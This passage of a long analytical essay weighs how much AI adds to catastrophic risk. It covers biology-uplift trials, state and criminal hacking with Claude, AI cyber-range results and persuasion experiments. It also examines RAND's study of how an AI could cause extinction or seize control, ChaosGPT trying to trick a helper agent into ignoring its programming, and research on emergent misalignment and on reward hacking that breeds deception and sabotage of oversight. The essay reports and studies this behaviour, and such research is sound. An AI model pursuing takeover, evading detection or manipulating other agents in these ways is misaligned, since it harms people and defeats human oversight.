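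It is unclear whether beginners are the right people to study, because trained biologists need less help and can make better use of it. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start designing laboratory trials for experts now, though it says these will be much harder to run. It also recommends a new trial every six months, because companies release models faster than researchers can finish a rigorous study. Active Site, for example, published its results in February 2026, six months after its participants had finished.

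Defences also differ for lone attackers and states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises policy analysts' argument that governments and companies may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. A state programme can mostly get both for itself, so other states have to deter it.

Officials have started to take the subject seriously but have not agreed on how close the danger is. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports the warning alongside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish. These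 results are compatible with what Rodriguez and colleagues found, since choosing pieces from a collection is only part of such a design.

### What Anthropic concludes and what it blocks

Anthropic uses two thresholds to classify the danger. A model crosses CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to make a new one.

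Anthropic treats its recent models as past CB-1 and short of CB-2, but with decreasing confidence. In June 2026 it called the judgement on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that several weaknesses of the previous model persist and limit the new model's ability to replace scarce experts. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz, an independent writer who reviews these reports, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has never said what score would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of testing will give warning when a model does reach CB-2.

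In Active Site's trial, beginners with AI did no better than beginners without it, but that doesn't rule out a model being past CB-1. The trial is older than all of these models. Anthropic is also deciding when to take precautions, and a company can sensibly take them before anyone has shown that a model would help an attacker.

The main precaution is to sell the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while the less restricted Mythos is open only to organisations that apply for access, for example for biomedical research or cybersecurity. The safeguards depend on classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests.

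Classifiers also block legitimate researchers, because vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same questions. Biologists were getting refusals in their ordinary work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still refusing work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an idea of how well this works in practice. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could also serve a weapons programme. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a dangerous strain of flu. The classifiers limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks the help was largely clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had a newer model write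 an entire grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Resellers also learned to use a rival company's model for any request that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. All five cases involved trained people backed by institutions, several with state support. The cases are evidence that professionals find the models useful for sensitive work, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an amateur could become a bioterrorist.

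### Crime and espionage

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory or a supplier, and an attacker can change failed code and run it again within seconds, whereas a biologist may wait days to find out that the cells have died. If the sceptic is right that the need for hands-on work and materials limits how much AI helps in biology, then AI should help much more with hacking, and it appears to.

Anthropic judges uplift in its misuse reports by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The table's figures come from Anthropic's investigations, with those for the first case taken from Particle News.

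| Operation | Who ran it | Scale | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion (reported August 2025) | A criminal | At least 17 organisations, some in healthcare and emergency services, with demands of about $75,000 to over $500,000 | Found targets, stole passwords and data, set the ransoms and wrote the notes |
| Espionage (reported November 2025) | A suspected state-sponsored group | Government and infrastructure targets in several countries | Explored networks, broke in and collected data, while people set the direction and ordered the final download |
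| Espionage (2026) | Suspected Russian state hackers | More than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine | Ran much of the operation, and rebuilt the hacking tools whenever security software detected them |
| Theft for extortion (2026) | A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | Nearly all of the work |
| Espionage (2026) | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for new security flaws, even while its owners were away |
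| Political hacking (2026) | One French-speaking activist | About 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions | Helped to write the tools, then managed teams of other AI agents |

In all of these cases the harmful goal came from people. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sums up the espionage of November 2025 as "human intent, AI execution", and the phrase fits the other cases fairly well.

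Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also studied 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders most commonly used AI to prepare for attacks, with 69% using it to help develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had already broken into, which is harder and more dangerous. But the share of accounts the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

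That rating adds points for the attacker, for how much the model could help, and for the damage. Adding would be a mistake in a formula for expected harm, as the crowded hotel example showed, but it matters less here because everyone on the list had already tried to attack somebody. A bigger problem is that Anthropic chose accounts it had plenty of detail about and got better at detecting misuse during the year, which may explain some of the rise.

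The finding most relevant to step 3 is that an attacker's technical sophistication, as judged from their requests, was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Anthropic says that investigators can no longer tell from the quality of an attack whether a government or one person is behind it, and that a year earlier, campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled operators.

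These cases have no control group, so nobody can say exactly how much the criminals would have stolen without AI. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale. Anthropic also has an interest in looking vigilant, and its investigators see only what people do with Claude. But when one operator gets into dozens of companies in a day and a half and AI does nearly all the work, it is hard to believe they would have done as well with a search engine.

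The attackers took data, money and secrets. None of these losses is a catastrophe in the sense used here, and a sceptic can fairly point out that they don't show AI would help someone commit mass killing. The attacks do show that when a job consists of skilled work at a computer, AI can do much of it for people who lack the skill.

### When the weapon is conventional

More and more of the work of building ordinary weapons is also done at a computer. Anthropic's September report describes six cases in which people used Claude for military purposes, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

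The group in northern Yemen was developing guided rockets and longer-range missiles. It already had hardware and some expertise, but it used Claude in place of software engineers, running several copies at once and giving each a job, such as writing or checking code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group split its work into pieces that looked harmless on their own. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

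In one of the Russian cases, a small team of freelancers was building a swarm of explosive drones. They designed the software so that the drones could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto circuit boards.

For a human attacker, AI is usually more like a hired assistant, whose value depends on the job, than like a weapon. The group in Yemen wanted rockets, and AI was a way to get better ones with fewer engineers. It would make little sense to ask whether the group found rockets easier than AI, yet Step 3 puts AI on the attacker's list of weapons, next to the rifle and the lorry.

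AI adds little for someone who plans to drive a lorry into a crowd, because the driver already knows how. So the sceptic is right about the easiest and most common attacks. For an amateur who wants a biological weapon, the best laboratory evidence shows at most a modest benefit from 2025 models, and the effect of today's models is uncertain. The benefit is already large for hackers, and it may be large for a weapons team that has workshops and explosives but too few programmers. AI helps people most when they already have nearly everything else they need, and some of those people work for governments.

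## What could an AI system acting on its own do that a human attacker could not?

The hackers in Anthropic's reports chose the victims and left much of the work to AI. An AI system acting on its own would have to do everything, including finding people or machines to do what it could not do from a computer. If it was bad at this, it could do little harm, whatever its goals.

In 2019, OpenAI had just built a language model called GPT-2 and invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss where the technology might lead. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), written in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, Carlini says that argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. GPT-2 was harmless only because it was so incompetent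 that it "couldn't do any harm if it tried". The people who worried about later models had the better argument.

Searle held that a machine without real malice is no danger. Malice also isn't enough to make a machine dangerous, since GPT-2 would have been just as harmless if it had hated everyone.

### Breaking into computers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models by having them attack simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and The Decoder reports that it would take human experts about 20 hours.

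AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but in Zero Energy a model had to discover a way in that the builders had not put there.

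AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed the institute's Zero Energy range without help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median computing cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

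Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main caveats. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter a great deal when judging the risk from an ordinary customer with bad intentions, but less here, because a system that had got out of its developer's control might not be running behind those safeguards anyway. The missing security team is a more serious caveat, because an intruder that nobody is looking for doesn't need to avoid detection.

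An outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, which used a separate set of hacking tasks, suggests that the noise could be a problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. On evasion, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, and the older model 51%. Irregular concluded that the new model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy was hardened too, so targets described that way evidently vary in difficulty.

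OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI said its own results supported the rating for both Astra models.

Attacks outside the laboratory have so far looked less impressive. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It found that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers did gain speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost. People were behind those attacks, but models acting without permission have relied on similar weaknesses. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations,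 mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

So far, AI's advantage over a good human hacker has been mostly speed and cost. That is still a large advantage. Most organisations survive because few skilled people have time to attack them, and they would be in trouble if a skilled attacker's work cost $168.

### Persuading people

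An AI that needs something done in the physical world may have to persuade a person to do it. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again.

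The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average they moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, while AI moved them by about 13. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

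The AI won because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it made 12 claims instead of 37 in the same time and did no better than the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a conversation contained, the further people's views tended to move, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. These results show no sign that the AI had a special power over the human mind.

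In the last experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to win donations to Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any amount of it. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers asked participants about the policies again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. That would be a problem for an election campaign. It might not matter to an AI that needed a technician to plug in a cable, because the cable would already be plugged in, just as the charity kept the money after the donors' enthusiasm wore off.

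But giving pennies to a children's charity is very different from helping with a murder. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether AI could talk anyone into something harmful, and their participants were strangers who had signed up for online surveys. An AI would probably do better by hiding the purpose of the request, because the technician would then have no reason to refuse.

### Failures on easy tasks

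The same generation of models still gets some very easy things wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group began with a question that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

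The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, which required a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of the groups. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved seeing, and giving the models longer to think helped much less with pictures than with text.

Individual people working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models did better than the average person on a single try. The researchers did not ask people the same question four times, and I doubt that everyone would have been consistent. The models' mistakes also seem to cluster in certain questions, which a model tends to get wrong repeatedly. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each of the 16 answers right, it would get all of them right only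 about 61% of the time, but the actual figure was 85.8%.

A mistake matters less to an attacker who can try again. A plan with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of working, has about a 37% chance of succeeding if a single failure ruins it. If each step can be repeated until it works, the plan is almost certain to succeed. An attacker hacking a network that nobody is watching can usually repeat failed steps. AISI's ranges have had no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model could fail repeatedly and lose little besides time and computing. A single failure is more likely to ruin a long conspiracy, because one odd message to the wrong person could expose it.

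Kelly and colleagues tested models on single questions without tools. An agent with tools can check some of its own work, and Zero Energy is good evidence that a model can finish a long and difficult job despite occasional silly mistakes. Such mistakes are a bigger obstacle when the job depends on sight, as most physical work does.

### An attacker or a weapon?

The sceptic compares AI with guns and bombs. An AI acting on its own would be like a weapon in some ways and more like the person using it in others.

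| | Human attacker | AI system acting on its own | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting more of them | Has to recruit and train accomplices | Can run on as many suitable computers as it can get | A factory has to make each one |
| Working pace | Needs sleep, and reads and types slowly | Works around the clock and writes in seconds | Fast, but only once someone uses it |
| Knowledge | Usually expert in one or two fields | Broad, with odd gaps | None |
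| Punishment | Usually fears prison or death | Cannot go to prison, but people can shut it down | No effect |
| If defenders block the way | Can look for another way | Can look for another way | Cannot change the plan |
| Physical needs | Food, money and somewhere to work | Electricity, chips, and people or robots to act for it | Someone to build, carry and aim it |

The ability to copy itself may be an AI's most important difference from a human attacker. A human's accomplices might give the plot away by boasting or losing their nerve, which copies of an AI would not do. The copies would also need no training. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would take $168,000 of computing, while few criminal groups could find 1,000 equally skilled hackers at any price.

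Copies need computers to run on, though, and the best models need specialised chips in data centres, whose owners can see who is using them and switch the machines off. They have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own equipment. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking, and its later tests of models up to February 2026 found a smaller gap. It warned that these results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview. If they do catch up, no company will be able to recall every copy.

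Carlini emphasises that AI makes existing crimes cheaper to commit. A scammer may have to research you for hours or days to impersonate your boss convincingly, so at present the scam is only worth trying on rich targets. A model can do the research in minutes for a tiny fraction of the cost. Carlini adds that most people are not ruthless enough to take an old person's savings, and that a person ordered to do something repugnant might refuse or tell a journalist. A model, Carlini writes, "will never refuse to do the work". That was too strong even in 2025, because companies train their models to refuse, and those refusals often work. But a system pursuing a harmful goal of its own would not need to be persuaded to act.

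An AI system is also hard to deter, because it can't be threatened with prison. The threat of shutdown may have some effect, because, as Russell argued, almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. Such a system might behave well while people could still shut it down, but this deterrence would be fragile.

It is harder to judge whether an AI could be more patient than a human attacker. An AI does not get bored, and in principle it could wait years for an opportunity. But humans can also persist for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its weapons programmes. AISI's test provides no evidence about whether a model could keep to a secret plan for that long, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to get into Zero Energy.

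People have a major advantage over AI because they have bodies. Anders Breivik drove a van bomb into Oslo, parked it and walked away. An AI would have to take over a machine that could do this, or get a person to do it. A human attacker can also go on shooting after the power fails, whereas an AI would stop working once its data centre lost both mains and backup power.

### RAND's study of extinction

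In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could overcome such obstacles and kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

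The study examines only whether an AI could succeed in killing us all, not whether it would try, and it excludes any disaster that leaves survivors. It is unusually clear because it separates capability from intent, as Singer's formula does.

**Nuclear war.** RAND thinks humanity would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland with radiation. Burning cities and forests would put soot into the air and cool the planet, but even if the AI targeted the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

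The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, describes three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, using propaganda about an enemy or false sensor data. Or it could break into the systems that control the weapons. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction, but mostly because it thinks people would survive the war, not because it found that the war could not happen.

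A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and RAND thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A pandemic would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 people.

RAND thinks that a combination of engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. Reaching everyone would be harder, because people on remote islands and in isolated settlements would cut themselves off as soon as they heard the news. If the diseases missed only one person in 100,000, about 82,000 would survive, and the AI would have to find and kill nearly all of them by other means. RAND expects that by then the power stations and networks that AI relies on would almost certainly have shut down for lack of workers. RAND could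 not say whether this scenario was likely, but did not rule it out.

**Greenhouse gases.** According to RAND, ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

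RAND called the release of these gases a true extinction threat that might refute its own hypothesis. According to The Sociable, RAND was less sure what AI would add, since the gases would be dangerous no matter who made them. The plan would be hard to carry out because making and releasing the gases would require an industry comparable in tonnage to the world's plastics industry. Someone would also have to hide its purpose from the workers, the neighbours and the scientists who measure the atmosphere.

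### Four things an AI would need

From these scenarios RAND drew up four requirements, and it concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail without all of them:

1. The AI would need extinction as its objective.
2. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
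4. It would need to keep running without people to maintain it.

The objective comes first because none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI that killed people as a side effect, or killed only those who got in its way, would stop long before it reached people on the most remote islands. RAND did not address whether an AI could come to have the objective of killing everyone.

Progress on physical systems has been mixed. AISI's simulated range Cooling Tower includes the computers that run industrial machinery. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete it, although the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never really reached the machinery. The Decoder has since reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to clear both ranges AISI was then using. Even so, switching off a simulated plant is much easier than running a real one for years to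 produce something it was not built to make.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger than it was when RAND was writing, because Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that AI can be more persuasive than experts. Staying hidden looks harder. Irregular tested two generations of OpenAI's models and found almost no improvement in evasion between them, and a plan involving a worldwide chemical industry would have to stay hidden from far more people than a computer break-in does.

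Running without people may be the hardest requirement to meet. Somebody has to mine coal or maintain turbines, repair power lines, and replace chips made in extremely complex factories. RAND assumed that an AI would need either human helpers or capable general-purpose robots for physical work, and robots are still far less advanced than chatbots. A commenter on one critique of the study thought this assumption was probably wrong for spreading disease, since existing drones could do it. That may be so, but those drones could not repair power stations.

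The greenhouse-gas scenario is different in this respect, because once enough gas is in the air, it keeps warming the planet for centuries, even without an AI to supervise. RAND's list of requirements for that scenario, as quoted by The Sociable, includes the objective, large-scale manufacturing and concealment, but not survival without people. The claim that an AI would need all four therefore seems too strong, since an AI that was not trying to preserve itself would not need to survive without people.

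### What if an AI took control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had studied the wrong kind of attack. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. If an AI could take power in a similar way, it could then cause human extinction by any method, over centuries if necessary.

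This is a good objection to RAND's reasoning about time and secrecy. An AI in control could order people to build a chemical industry, so it would not have to hide one. It could also take its time finding isolated survivors, while human workers kept the power stations running until it had machines to replace them.

However, the 1,150 deaths in Rotterdam were enough to make the Dutch surrender because hundreds of thousands of German soldiers had already invaded the country and Germany was threatening to bomb more cities. An AI would need a comparable means of coercion, such as control of weapons or the power supply, and people willing to carry out its orders.

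In a related complaint, a commenter on the reply argued that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, so the reply had changed the question. RAND had deliberately considered only methods that might cause extinction, and it was not trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war. Another objection in the comments was that even a very clever AI would have limited tools, and that critics should describe at least one strategy that would work.

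Control of a state makes every method of harm easier. A ruler can order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext and then use them on everyone else. Past genocides needed no advanced technology, because their organisers controlled the state.

I think the commenters are right that taking control is different from killing everyone, and that nobody in the exchange explains in detail how an AI would do it. But the reply is right that control would remove most of the obstacles RAND found. The remaining question is whether an AI could take and keep control, which RAND did not study. An AI might need only to break into important systems, pay or deceive people, and ensure that removing it would do too much damage. Models from late 2026 can do some of this in tests. Governing billions of people who want to get rid of the AI would be much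 harder, and human rulers with large armies have often failed to govern hostile populations.

### Ordinary weapons, well coordinated

If control is what matters, an AI would not need an exotic weapon. The killers in the Rwandan genocide used mostly machetes and guns, but officials organised them and radio stations urged them on. Organising and urging can both be done with words, which AI produces faster than any person.

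RAND accepts that ordinary methods could work together. A disease would not have to kill quite as many people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. RAND also warns that a ruined society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A few thousand survivors might in theory be enough to rebuild the species but could still die out after one bad volcanic winter. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that events in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

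This doesn't mean that an AI could persuade a nation's people to murder their neighbours just by posting messages. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide had a government, local officials who knew everyone's address, and decades of hatred to build on. An AI might be able to exploit an existing government and existing hatreds, but starting without them would be far more difficult.

The warheads, diseases and gases that RAND considered are all conventional means of harm, and Vermeer writes that humans "don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". An AI that wanted to kill millions would probably use such means too, so in all these scenarios it seems odd for the sceptic to call the AI less dangerous than the weapons it would be using.

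### Disasters that RAND did not count

By RAND's standard, neither an AI that launched every nuclear weapon nor a disease that killed 99% of humanity would be an extinction threat. Vermeer calls such a nuclear war "cataclysmic", and it could easily kill hundreds of millions of people. The Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that the full report treats two of the routes to nuclear war, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. The study is mostly about why the last few thousand people would be hard to kill, and almost everyone who died in a catastrophe would die before that difficulty arose. It therefore can't support the sceptic's claim that a malicious AI adds little to the danger.

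Some of RAND's conclusions will also hold up better than others as AI improves. The number of warheads, the area of the world's farmland and the remoteness of some islands do not depend on AI's abilities. The difficulty of deceiving people, staying hidden and working without human maintenance does depend on them, or on progress in robotics. Those difficulties can change quickly, and RAND published its study about a year and a half before GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy.

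People who worry about superintelligence go further and say that RAND should not have restricted itself to three methods, because a system much cleverer than RAND's researchers might find a fourth. This is possible but very hard to test, since no list of methods could be long enough to rule it out. RAND's approach at least produced definite claims that later evidence could overturn, such as the claim that an AI would need robots or human helpers. Vermeer's conclusion was less reassuring than his hypothesis. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that has everything on RAND's list of requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

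## Where could an AI system's harmful intent come from, and must it be malice?

RAND concluded that an AI could kill everyone only if extinction was its objective, but did not study how an AI might acquire that or any other harmful objective. The simplest way is for a person to give it one in a typed instruction.

### An agent told to destroy humanity

In April 2023 somebody gave an AI system goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and set it to run until it had achieved them. They used a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model set its own tasks, search the web, save notes and carry on without further instructions. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the modified version, ChaosGPT, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

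VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes how ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It tweeted about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then started a second GPT-3.5 agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the agent into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching by itself. At the time of the report, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

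ChaosGPT is a rare case of stated malice. It aimed to destroy humanity as an end in itself, and it tried another approach when its helper would not cooperate. But it could do little more than search and tweet, so it was no danger to anyone. The same goal would be far more worrying in an agent that can break into a hardened network, if its safeguards failed.

The user may have been joking, but the agent would have followed the instructions either way. The helper also ran on GPT-3.5, yet it talked about peace while ChaosGPT planned for destruction. Evidently the same model could do either, depending on its instructions.

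### Training that brings out a villain

A model can also pick up harmful tendencies from training that nobody designed to produce them. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, by accident according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They were fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Their examples were 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with replies that contained security flaws.

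The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give alarming answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Most of the model's answers were still harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer because Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards, for showing interesting behaviour (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

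Betley's team also trained two control models, one on secure code and one on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. Neither showed the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), so the flaws alone were not the cause. The effect seems to depend on whether the user asked for the flawed code or was given it unknowingly.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect without code by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

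Wang and colleagues also produced the harmful behavior through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from example answers. Their grader gave high scores to wrong answers. A score carries very little information, so it is unlikely to have taught the model how a villain talks. They suggest that the training drew on something the model already contained.

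To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity inside a model into many parts that researchers can try to interpret. One part, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they strengthened it in an ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models gave fewer of them. Some models that write out their reasoning mentioned having a "bad boy persona".

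In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents of the kind developers use for training and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This makes sense because a model that learns to predict text has to predict what villains say as well as what doctors say. Fine-tuning on bad behaviour may then make the model more likely to write as a villain would.

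Nadaf tested this explanation on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model the same passages with the speaker described as reckless one time and cautious the other, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that pattern of activity throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to the model without harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

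These results are striking, but they come from one model. The block also stopped that model from learning the narrow bad habit, so it may have prevented the learning altogether instead of keeping the habit from spreading. Betley's control also did not work as expected at this size. Nadaf's models trained on code framed as educational gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the plain insecure code.

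Researchers disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues describe three rival explanations: a misaligned persona that training strengthens, the intent that the training examples imply, and properties of the training process itself. Supporters of each have used different models and data, so nobody has yet tested the three against one another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects to explanations that treat models like people, and proposes studying how similar the model's internal representations of the training examples and the test questions are.

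The effect is less common than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. One of the two was DeepSeek-V3.1, which they asked to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint.

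The effect usually appeared late, when the models had already learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs where it occurred, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. It is also easy to reverse, since Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. But both of the consistently affected models were very large, so developers can't assume the problem will disappear as models grow.

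Some of these answers are more vicious than anything ChaosGPT produced, but the models were only answering questions, and recommending a bank robbery is different from attempting one. The difference would shrink if the same model were running an agent, because an agent playing a thief might empty someone's bank account if it had access.

Wang and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut its developers did not want. Models that learned to do this on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, both of which are useful for reward hacking, but they did not become broadly malicious.

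### Harm as a means

A system could do great harm without a malicious user or a villainous persona if harm helped it achieve something else. The usual argument for this combines two ideas that Bostrom helped popularize.

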